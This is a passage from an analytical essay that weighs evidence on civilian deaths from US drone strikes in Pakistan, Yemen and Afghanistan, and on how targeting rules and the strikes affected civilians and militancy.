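| New America Foundation | 2,227–3,612 | 258–307 | 7–14% | 12% | 8.5% |
| Long War Journal | 2,903 | 156 | not given | 5% | 5% |

The Bureau's data give a civilian share of 10 per cent if the lowest count of civilians is divided by the highest count of total deaths, and 40 per cent if the highest count of civilians is divided by the lowest count of total deaths. These are the outer limits of what the data allow, and neither is likely. For the upper limit to be true, the sources that reported the most civilian deaths would have to be right about civilians in strike after strike, while the sources that reported the fewest deaths were right about the total. A range of 17 to 24 per cent is a fairer summary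 of the Bureau's work.

The civilian share in New America's count falls as the total rises, because its high and low totals differ by 1,385 deaths but its civilian figures differ by only 49. Nearly all the doubtful deaths are therefore ones it does not class as civilian. All of these ranges reflect disagreements among news reports rather than statistical margins of error, and they exclude any death that nobody reported.

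The totals have changed little since then. New America's *Quietly, Pakistan Wages a Deadly Drone Campaign Inside Its Own Borders* (2025) notes that nobody has documented an American strike in Pakistan since mid-2018. The Bureau's latest figures, in Airwars' *Strikes in Pakistan*, are 430 strikes and 2,515 to 4,026 dead, of whom 424 to 969 were civilians, including 172 to 207 children. Civilians again make up about 17 per cent of the dead using the low figures and 24 per cent using the high ones. A Wikipedia article, *American drone strikes in Pakistan*, gives New America's count of civilian dead as 245 to 303 and the Long War Journal's as 158.

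Earlier counts changed much more. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *A picture of war* (2012) gave a minimum of 474 civilian deaths, well above the 416 in Gusterson's later book, even though the strikes had continued in between. Long War Journal's *Low civilian casualties in US air campaign in Pakistan* (2009) quotes a New America estimate of 250 civilians and at least 500 militants killed since 2006. That civilian figure already exceeded New America's current minimum for the entire campaign. The groups evidently remove civilian deaths from their counts as well as add them, which is to their credit, but the early figures were too uncertain to quote as facts.

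In Yemen even the number of strikes is uncertain. The US military announced that it had carried out at least 120 there in 2017, but New America's *The Drones in Pakistan Are Silent* (2018) found specific reports of only 48 operations. Long War Journal's *US airstrikes in the Long War* only estimates that year's total, because the military had stopped issuing statements on individual strikes. Unless some of the 48 operations included several strikes, a civilian total based on press reports would leave out about three-fifths of the attacks. A study by Columbia Law School and the Sana'a Center for Strategic Studies, cited by The Intercept (2017), found that the United States had acknowledged only about a fifth of its reported drone strikes. A death toll for Yemen is therefore much less complete than one for Pakistan.

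### The government's figures

Before 2016 the government's estimates came mostly from anonymous officials. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes one who in April 2009 put civilian deaths in Pakistan at "just over 20", and another who in May 2010 put them at under 30. In 2011 an official told the Bureau that the strikes had killed about 2,050 people, all but 50 of them combatants, according to a Bureau article that Loewenstein reposted.

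The same year, Brennan said in his defence of drones that they had not killed a single civilian. Gusterson reports the remark without a time limit, but it seems to have covered only about a year. Roggio, whose own count is the lowest of the three, called "zero civilian casualties in a year" absurd. The Express Tribune reported that the Bureau had found credible evidence of at least 45 civilian deaths in about ten strikes during that period.

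One of the disputed cases from those months in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Get the data* (2011) is a December 2010 strike in the village of Khushali. A missile hit a vehicle, and a suspect escaped into a shop. The drone then fired into the shop and killed him and the two shopkeepers, though some later reports claimed that everyone inside was a militant. Without an investigation on the ground, an official could record two civilian deaths or none and cite a news story for either count.

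In July 2016 the Obama administration finally published a count of its strikes outside conventional battlefields. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Questioning Obama's Drone Deaths Data* reports the administration's figures as 473 strikes, with 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 civilians killed. By these figures, civilians made up 2.6 per cent of the dead using both low estimates and 4.3 per cent using both high ones. The count left out the Bush years and, as War on the Rocks notes, did not explain its method or break the figures down by country, so it can't be compared directly with the Pakistan totals.

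The government and the Bureau gave similar figures for how many people had died. A Bureau article on TRANSCEND put the White House's minimum at 2,436 and the Bureau's own at 2,753. They may have disagreed partly about the extra 317 people in the Bureau's count and partly about which of the others were civilians.

A reported counting rule could explain some of the second disagreement. CIA analysts complained that the White House counted every man of military age in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence explicitly proved him innocent after his death. The journalist Glenn Greenwald quotes one analyst: "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are." *Der Spiegel* described a similar practice in Afghanistan, where the military treated bodyguards, drivers and male attendants as enemy combatants whether or not they were. The American commander there, General Stanley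 McChrystal, banned the term "military-aged males" in 2010 because he feared it implied that every adult man was a combatant. Counting men of uncertain status as combatants lowers the civilian count without changing the total number of dead. The evidence for the rule comes largely from anonymous insiders, so it is hard to say how consistently officials applied it.

Ben Emmerson, a UN special rapporteur, estimated that drones had killed 400 to 600 civilians in Pakistan, including eighty children at a religious school in 2006. His estimate is well above New America's figure and overlaps the lower part of the Bureau's range. Emmerson had seen a confidential study by officials in the tribal areas' administration. The New Republic mentions a leaked document from the same administration that recorded at least 147 civilian deaths, 94 of them children, from 2006 to 2009. Internal records are less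 likely than press statements to be propaganda, but they still come from Pakistani officials, so they are not a fully independent check on newspapers that quote those officials.

Even an honest official count could be too low, because an overhead camera can record people who step outdoors but may never show a captive or a woman in purdah. Hours of surveillance had not revealed the two hostages who died in the January 2015 strike. The United States had strong reason to find out what had happened to them, but if they had been women of the household, the official record might still omit them. CNA, a research organisation close to the American military, suggests that difficulty recognising civilian deaths from the air may be one reason official figures are lower than others.

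Strikes on buildings make the civilian dead harder to count. Airwars reports the Bureau's finding that over 60 per cent of CIA strikes in Pakistan hit domestic buildings, although international forces in Afghanistan had mostly banned air attacks on buildings from 2008. Gusterson notes that after 2010 the CIA struck cars more often to spare civilians, which also makes the dead easier to count.

### Fair's objections

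Christine Fair, a security scholar at Georgetown University, thinks the trackers' data are "most certainly deeply flawed". In *Drones, spies, terrorists, and second-class citizenship in Pakistan*, Fair (2014) points out that Pakistani newspapers get their casualty figures from the Taliban or from officials, and that foreign papers copy them with hardly any checking. A colonial-era law barred Pakistanis without family ties from entering the tribal areas, and foreigners needed permission and usually an escort. Fair blames Pakistan at least as much as the United States for the secrecy, because Pakistan insisted from the start that the programme be covert.

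She also doubts some of the physical evidence. Pakistani media have exposed fraudulent photographs of supposed drone victims, and a bribe can buy a false birth or death certificate. Investigators in Waziristan also have to establish that a drone, and not another weapon, caused a particular death. Crawford writes that militants had killed thousands of civilians in Pakistan and that the army had killed others with mortars and bombs.

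Fair does not consider the task hopeless, and she praises Sebastian Abbot of the Associated Press, who sent reporters based in Waziristan to the sites of ten of the deadliest strikes of the previous 18 months. According to the roughly eighty villagers they interviewed, 70 per cent of the dead were combatants, or nearly 90 per cent if the Datta Khel strike is excluded. This is good evidence against the belief that drones killed mostly civilians, especially because villagers afraid of the Taliban had little reason to exaggerate the number of dead fighters.

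But the investigation also supports the critics. Chris Woods of the Bureau told Global Issues (*Report Claims No Pakistani Civilian Deaths from Drones in 2012*, 2012) that the investigation had uncovered previously unknown civilian deaths in a fifth of the strikes it sampled. Its 30 per cent share of non-combatants is also higher than any of the trackers' matched figures, though the reporters had chosen exceptionally deadly strikes.

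Fair's criticisms rule out any precise civilian percentage, but they do much less to weaken Gusterson's main conclusion, that civilian deaths were considerably higher than American leaders had admitted when he wrote. The Long War Journal relied on American officials and presumed that the dead were militants, yet it had still counted 94 civilian deaths by late 2009, well above the 50 an official conceded two years later.

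The case against the July 2016 count, published after the book, is weaker. Only about sixty of the Journal's 156 deaths date from after late 2009, and they would fit within the official range. So the argument depends on the Bureau's figures and on named victims. The 52 civilians named by Grut and Shah, from one country in one year, would account for almost half of the official maximum for most of Obama's presidency.

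Gusterson also says that looser targeting rules substantially increased civilian casualty rates, but the counts do not establish this. The Long War Journal counted nearly 10 per cent of the dead as civilians up to late 2009 and about 3 per cent after that. New America's estimate of the civilian share also fell, from a third in 2009 to between 7 and 14 per cent in the book. The recorded share therefore fell during years when signature strikes were common. Smaller missiles and attacks on cars may have helped reduce it.

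Officials who mistake unknown men for militants before a signature strike will probably report them as militants afterwards. The recorded share of civilians among the dead could therefore fall even as crews killed more innocent men, so the counts can neither confirm nor refute Gusterson's claim about rates.

### Who is a civilian?

Each of these counts divides the dead into civilians and combatants, apart from the few it lists as unknown. Gusterson doubts that people in Waziristan can be divided so neatly, since money, clan loyalty, fear and the duty of hospitality can lead them to help insurgents. He borrows Steve Coll's example of a young man with a gun outside a *hujra*, or guesthouse. The man might have volunteered for the Taliban, been recruited against his will or given in to violence.

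Ramazani takes nearly the opposite view. In *Killer Drones, Legal Ethics, and the Inconvenient Referent*, he argues that international law has given "combatant" and "civilian" fairly stable meanings, and that governments invent uncertainty to get round them. Wolfendale, in *When Drone Warfare is Terrorism*, gives an example from a 2019 air strike in Syria. The US military acknowledged sixteen dead fighters and four dead civilians, but said it was not clear that the other sixty people were civilians, partly because women and children in Islamic State sometimes took up arms.

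Ramazani is right about many of Gusterson's cases, because legal status depends more on what people do than on why they do it. Coercion and money make it harder to blame someone, but they don't always make his status harder to determine. A conscript who shoots at soldiers is a lawful target even if somebody forced him to join. A family that feeds fighters out of fear does not usually become a lawful target.

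Part-time fighters are harder to classify, since lawyers disagree about how long a civilian who takes part in fighting loses protection. Press reports rarely contain enough detail to apply either view. In July 2011 a strike killed five "youngsters". One newspaper called them associates of the Haqqani network, while a professor described one as an innocent and gifted student. Grut and Shah counted them as militants but admitted that they did not know what the association involved.

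This uncertainty weakens Gusterson's use of the counts. If nobody can say what "civilian" means in Waziristan, he can't treat the Bureau's count of 416 to 959 as a measure of how far officials understated the truth. The problem is worst for his percentages, because calculating one requires putting every dead man in a category.

But his charge that officials misled the public requires only a minimum count of the dead who were civilians by any reasonable definition, such as young children. In 2011, when the official estimate was 50 non-combatant deaths, the Bureau had reports of more than 160 dead children. Some of them may have been teenage fighters, and some of the reports may have been false. Still, more than two-thirds of the reports would have to be false or concern fighters for the children alone to fit within the government's total.

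## What comparisons and interviews show about the effects of the strikes

Death tolls do not explain why crews killed more civilians in one year than in another, or how the strikes affected survivors. Gusterson argues that a government's rules affect civilian deaths more than its choice of aircraft, and that the strikes strengthen the insurgencies they are meant to defeat. He also thinks drones frighten whole communities, even when few people die. Researchers have tested parts of this argument with military records, casualty data, phone records and interviews.

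### Drones and jets in Afghanistan

Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organisation CNA, used classified records to compare drones with manned aircraft in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. He found that a drone strike was ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as a strike by a manned aircraft.

Lewis compared rates of civilian harm, not totals, as he explained in a message quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*. The difference is easy to miss in the Guardian's report, quoted in Geographical Imaginations (2013), that drones had caused ten times more civilian casualties than manned fighters. If jets attacked 1,000 times and harmed civilians in 10 of those attacks, while drones attacked 100 times and also harmed civilians in 10, the drones' rate would be ten times higher even though both had harmed civilians in the same number of attacks. In the real data,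 attacks that harmed civilians caused about the same number of casualties on average, whichever aircraft carried them out.

Outsiders cannot check the result, because the military has not released the number of attacks or the details of each one. If the military mostly used drones to hunt men in villages and jets to support troops in open country, the difference in missions could explain much of the gap. A drone that stays overhead may also record casualties that a departing jet would miss. Lewis himself does not expect the same ratio in other places or periods.

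Lewis attributes the difference more to procedure than to the aircraft. In an unclassified 2014 report, he argued that most incidents probably began with a mistaken identification, such as when troops took men digging drainage ditches for insurgents burying a bomb. Between 2006 and 2009, the military in Afghanistan investigated such incidents one at a time, changed its guidance and then made similar mistakes again. Lewis thinks the military stopped repeating these mistakes only when an independent team examined several years of incidents together.

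His comparison is good evidence against the optimistic form of drone essentialism, the belief that a drone's cameras and precise missiles are enough to protect civilians, but it is not evidence that drones are inherently worse than jets.

### Why civilian deaths fell in Pakistan

American strikes in Pakistan fell from 118 in 2010 to 70 in 2011 and 48 in 2012, according to Fair's figures. Civilian deaths fell much faster. The table uses totals that Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, calculated from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's data, taking the midpoint between the low and high count for each strike.

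| Period | Strikes | Civilian deaths | Civilian deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2011 | 263 | 607 | 2.3 |
| July 2011 to May 2013 | 106 | 83 | 0.8 |
| After May 2013 | 61 | 7 | 0.1 |

The average number of strikes per month fell by about 39 per cent after July 2011, while civilian deaths per month fell by about 86 per cent. The drop in strikes therefore explains only part of the fall in civilian deaths.

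Gusterson attributes the drop in strikes mainly to diplomacy. In 2011 a CIA operative, Raymond Davis, shot two men dead in Lahore, a drone hit the jirga at Datta Khel, and American special forces killed Osama bin Laden without Pakistan's permission. The American ambassador warned that relations were badly strained, and the administration slowed the strikes. Gusterson gives other reasons why each strike killed fewer civilians. The Reaper could carry smaller weapons than the Predator, and the CIA began to attack cars more often than houses. In May 2013, Obama announced that a strike would require near certainty that no civilian would be killed or injured.

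The announcement came too late to explain most of the fall, since the table shows that the rate had already dropped by about two-thirds before Obama spoke. Owen Bennett-Jones, writing for the Bureau, counted 416 to 953 civilian deaths in Pakistan before the speech and at most six in the 42 strikes that followed, but those totals don't show the earlier drop.

Raman and colleagues argue that the rule worked because officials were applying it long before the speech. Officials who had run the policy told them the rule came into use 18 to 30 months earlier. Under President Bush, crews had needed only "reasonable" certainty. The stricter standard gave more weight to the intelligence officer's assessment, the computer estimate of civilian harm and the lawyers' review.

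Raman and colleagues estimated the effect by drawing one trend line through monthly civilian deaths before July 2011 and another through those after, then measuring the gap between the lines at that date. They found about 12 fewer deaths a month when they used 22 months on either side, and about nine fewer when they used 48. There was no similar break in the number of strikes or the number of combatants killed. They also ran a simulation that assigned each later strike the civilian death toll of a randomly chosen earlier strike under Obama, and concluded that the policy had saved about 320 lives.

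These estimates are less secure than they look. By the most cautious of the study's three calculations, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7 per cent of the time with the shorter window and 14 per cent with the longer one. Researchers usually want less than 5 per cent. The team also chose July 2011 partly by searching the same data for the point where the trend broke, which made them more likely to find a jump there. Their method gives most weight to the months nearest the cut-off, so the Datta Khel strike, only four months earlier, may by itself account for much of the gap.

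Other things also changed in 2011. Ansari (2022), in *Precise and Popular*, writes that the Datta Khel strike led to an internal review, which gave the State Department more say over strikes. Pakistani leaders received advance notice of some strikes, and the CIA stopped attacking while Pakistani officials were visiting Washington. Raman and colleagues treat better technology as secondary because the standard governed how crews used it. They may be right, but their data cannot separate the effect of the stricter standard from that of a smaller warhead introduced in the same years.

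The civil liberties lawyer Jameel Jaffer thinks Obama's limits made a difference "only at the margins". In an article for the Modern War Institute, Raman and colleagues reply that critics like Jaffer have missed the policy's effect because they treat Obama's speech as its starting point.

Nobody has shown how much each change contributed. But within a few years, crews flying much the same aircraft over the same region were killing far fewer civilians per strike. Apart from the smaller weapons, the likely causes are all decisions about when and how to attack. This is the best evidence for Gusterson's view that the harm drones do depends on how they are used. Even the strict standard did not prevent every death. Ansari writes that no local civilian was reported killed in Pakistan from 2013 onwards, but that excludes the two Western hostages who died in January 2015.

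### The rules after Obama

The Obama administration never applied the near-certainty standard to "areas of active hostilities", which in 2015 included Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. Harold Koh, who had defended the drone campaign, said rules with such exemptions were "of relatively limited value".

The framework that followed Obama's still required near certainty that no civilian would be hurt, but only reasonable certainty that the target was present, according to Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting*. The lower standard for the target also weakens the protection for civilians, because a crew that is wrong about who is in a car may also be wrong that there are no civilians in it.

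President Biden issued his own rules in October 2022. Trump rescinded them on 30 January 2025 and brought back the rules from his first term, which were still in force when the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) appeared. Hegseth then signed a directive that gave commanders more freedom to order strikes outside conventional battlefields and let them target a wider range of people, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. An official told Air Force Times (2025) that military leaders thought the Biden White House had slowed attacks on time-sensitive targets by being too closely involved in approving strikes.

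The Pentagon had also started a programme in 2022 to reduce civilian harm, with more planning before attacks and real-time maps of where civilians were. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told her that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year.

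The Pentagon has acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). Zahn (2026) says in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* that the military has not accounted for dozens of other victims. The official figure covers all operations except the attacks on alleged drug boats, so it does not isolate the effect of the looser rules on the civilian toll of drone strikes.

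### Do the strikes create more insurgents?

Gusterson traces the loosening of the rules partly to a scandal over the treatment of prisoners. In 2004 the CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, warned that officers might face prosecution for waterboarding detainees and depriving them of sleep. Until then, according to the journalist Mark Mazzetti, many people in the agency had disliked the idea of armed drones and were glad to have given up assassination. Killing suspects from the air now looked cleaner than interrogating them. Within a few years, some analysts were complaining that they could not get information from insurgents who had been killed.

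He finds another cause in the war. American officials thought of an insurgency as a limited number of bad men, so they expected killing enough of them to end it. Gusterson thinks the killings brought in new fighters, including relatives who wanted revenge and neighbours who resented the foreigners. As the insurgency grew, officials who believed in drones asked for longer target lists and looser rules. More innocent people then died, which produced more recruits.

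Gusterson notes that the man who tried to bomb Times Square, the man who plotted to attack the New York subway and the suicide bomber who struck an American base at Khost all said that drone strikes had angered them. Drone strikes can therefore be part of a terrorist's stated motive, but these statements do not show whether the men would have stayed peaceful without the strikes, or how many other people felt the same anger and did nothing.

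Gusterson's only numerical evidence for the spiral is an internal Pentagon study by Rex Rivolo. Rivolo examined 200 cases from 2007 in which American forces had eliminated a local insurgent commander. He compared the number of roadside bomb attacks in the 30 days before and the 30 days after. Attacks within three kilometres of the commander's base rose by an average of 40 per cent. Rivolo concluded that the new commanders, often relatives of the dead man, wanted revenge and had to prove themselves.

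The rise in attacks is a serious problem for anyone who expects quick results from killing commanders. But Gusterson does not say how many of the 200 died in drone strikes, and he mentions no comparison with places where the commander survived. If American forces targeted commanders where fighting was already getting worse, attacks might have risen anyway. A month is also too short to show whether the group recovered or collapsed.

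Studies of Pakistan have mostly suggested the opposite. Patrick Johnston and Anoop Sarbahi (2016), in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, used data from 2007 to 2011 and found that drone strikes were associated with fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks. They could not test whether the strikes brought in recruits. Asfandyar Mir (2018), in *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness?*, argues that the campaign in Waziristan did real damage to armed groups once the United States could identify their members and act quickly on intelligence.

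Aqil Shah (2018) looked at recruitment directly in *Do US Drone Strikes Cause Blowback?*, using surveys, the trials of convicted terrorists, and interviews with people from North Waziristan. He found little sign that strikes drove people to join militant groups. Political and economic grievances, repression by the Pakistani army, and forced recruitment by the militants mattered more.

Ansari also disagrees with Rivolo about what happens after a leader dies. Drones killed three successive chiefs of the Pakistani Taliban, in 2009, 2013 and 2018. She writes that factions fought over command, and that the group split and lost the money it had been extorting from local people. Both accounts may be right, since an ambitious new commander can order more bombings in his first month while the organisation slowly breaks up.

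*The drawbacks of drones* offers a different explanation of how strikes might increase violence. In the Pakistani data it covers, civilian deaths from drones had no discernible effect on terrorism, but strikes that killed militants led to more attacks on civilians in the cities. The paper suggests that militants moved to places where drones could not follow, and found civilians there easier to attack than the government. If so, a strike can increase terrorism even when it kills only its intended targets. This weakens the case for drones, but it does not support the idea that civilian deaths produce recruits.

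Gusterson's spiral also depends on a growing insurgency leading officials to loosen the rules. The approval of signature strikes in 2008 fits this account, since it came as more Taliban fighters were crossing into Afghanistan. But if the process fed itself without limit, strikes should have kept increasing after 2010. Instead, pressure from Pakistan, human rights groups and European governments helped bring them down. Gusterson concedes that the slippage "was not irreversible". His spiral is better understood as a pressure that officials can resist, and sometimes did.

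### Living under drones

Many of the best-known accounts of life under drones come from *Living Under Drones*, a 2012 report by the Stanford and New York University law schools based on about 130 interviews with victims, witnesses, humanitarian workers and others. Jennifer Gibson, who co-wrote the report, summarised what the researchers heard in the Los Angeles Times' *Living with death by drone*. She and her colleagues spoke to more than 60 people from North Waziristan, where as many as six drones might hover over a village at once and people heard them day and night.

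The fear changed how people behaved. Parents kept children home from school, women avoided meeting in markets, and drivers were afraid to bring in food. Fear of further strikes kept people from funerals and delayed help for the wounded, and fear of informants made them reluctant to invite anyone home. A humanitarian worker who had been in New York on 11 September 2001 said the atmosphere felt much the same in both places.

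The main objection to the report is about how the researchers found these people. The Foundation for Fundamental Rights, a Pakistani legal charity that represents victims of drone strikes, helped arrange most of the interviews with residents. Gibson worked for Reprieve, which also represents victims. People who reach a researcher through a victims' lawyer are more likely than their neighbours to have lost a relative, and probably more likely to oppose the strikes. Fair adds that the report treats everyone at the Datta Khel jirga as innocent, without considering that militants may have been there.

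These are good reasons not to read the report as an opinion survey, but weaker reasons to doubt that people avoided funerals or that an agency delayed its help. Witnesses can describe such behavior accurately whatever they think of American policy.

Ansari got very different answers when she interviewed 116 people from across the tribal areas, including elders, students, journalists, lawyers and families returning after displacement. Two-thirds supported the drone campaign. They said drones had killed militants whom neither local militias nor the Pakistani army could defeat, and had done little harm to others. One man from South Waziristan called the drone "a justice-delivering technology", because residents had no means to fight the Taliban themselves. Another had watched drones overhead every day for weeks but had never seen a strike. He said this was because his village had no militants.

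Ansari looked for people of different backgrounds and politics, but she did not draw a random sample, so her two-thirds figure, like the law schools' interviews, does not measure public opinion. Her explanation for the support is also doubtful. She says her respondents opposed drones in the early years and came to support them between 2009 and 2011 because the targeting improved. But in the study by Raman and colleagues, civilian deaths clearly fall only from July 2011. Hatred of the Taliban, which Ansari also describes, may have changed more minds than better targeting did.

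Phone records avoid some of the problems of interviews. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision*, Aidan Milliff and three colleagues describe using phone records from nearly half of Yemen's adults to compare movements before and after 74 drone strikes between 2010 and 2012. On average, about 5 per cent of the people near a strike left the area within a day, and more than a fifth of those who left were still away a month later. Strikes that killed civilians drove out more people, but many also fled when no civilian had died. After five major attacks without drones, including a bombing at the presidential palace, an average of 1.7 per cent left.

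The researchers think the best explanation is "anticipatory fear", the expectation that an unseen aircraft may come back. The phone data show that people moved, but not why. The comparison with the other attacks is also rough, because city residents may respond to a bombing differently from villagers. The study also leaves out 34 strikes in districts that had no phone towers. Still, nobody chose these people for their opinions or asked them to describe their feelings, and their movements fit what the law schools heard in Waziristan.

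Ansari's interviews do not contradict this, because a villager can be glad that a drone killed the local Taliban commander and still be afraid to attend a neighbour's funeral.
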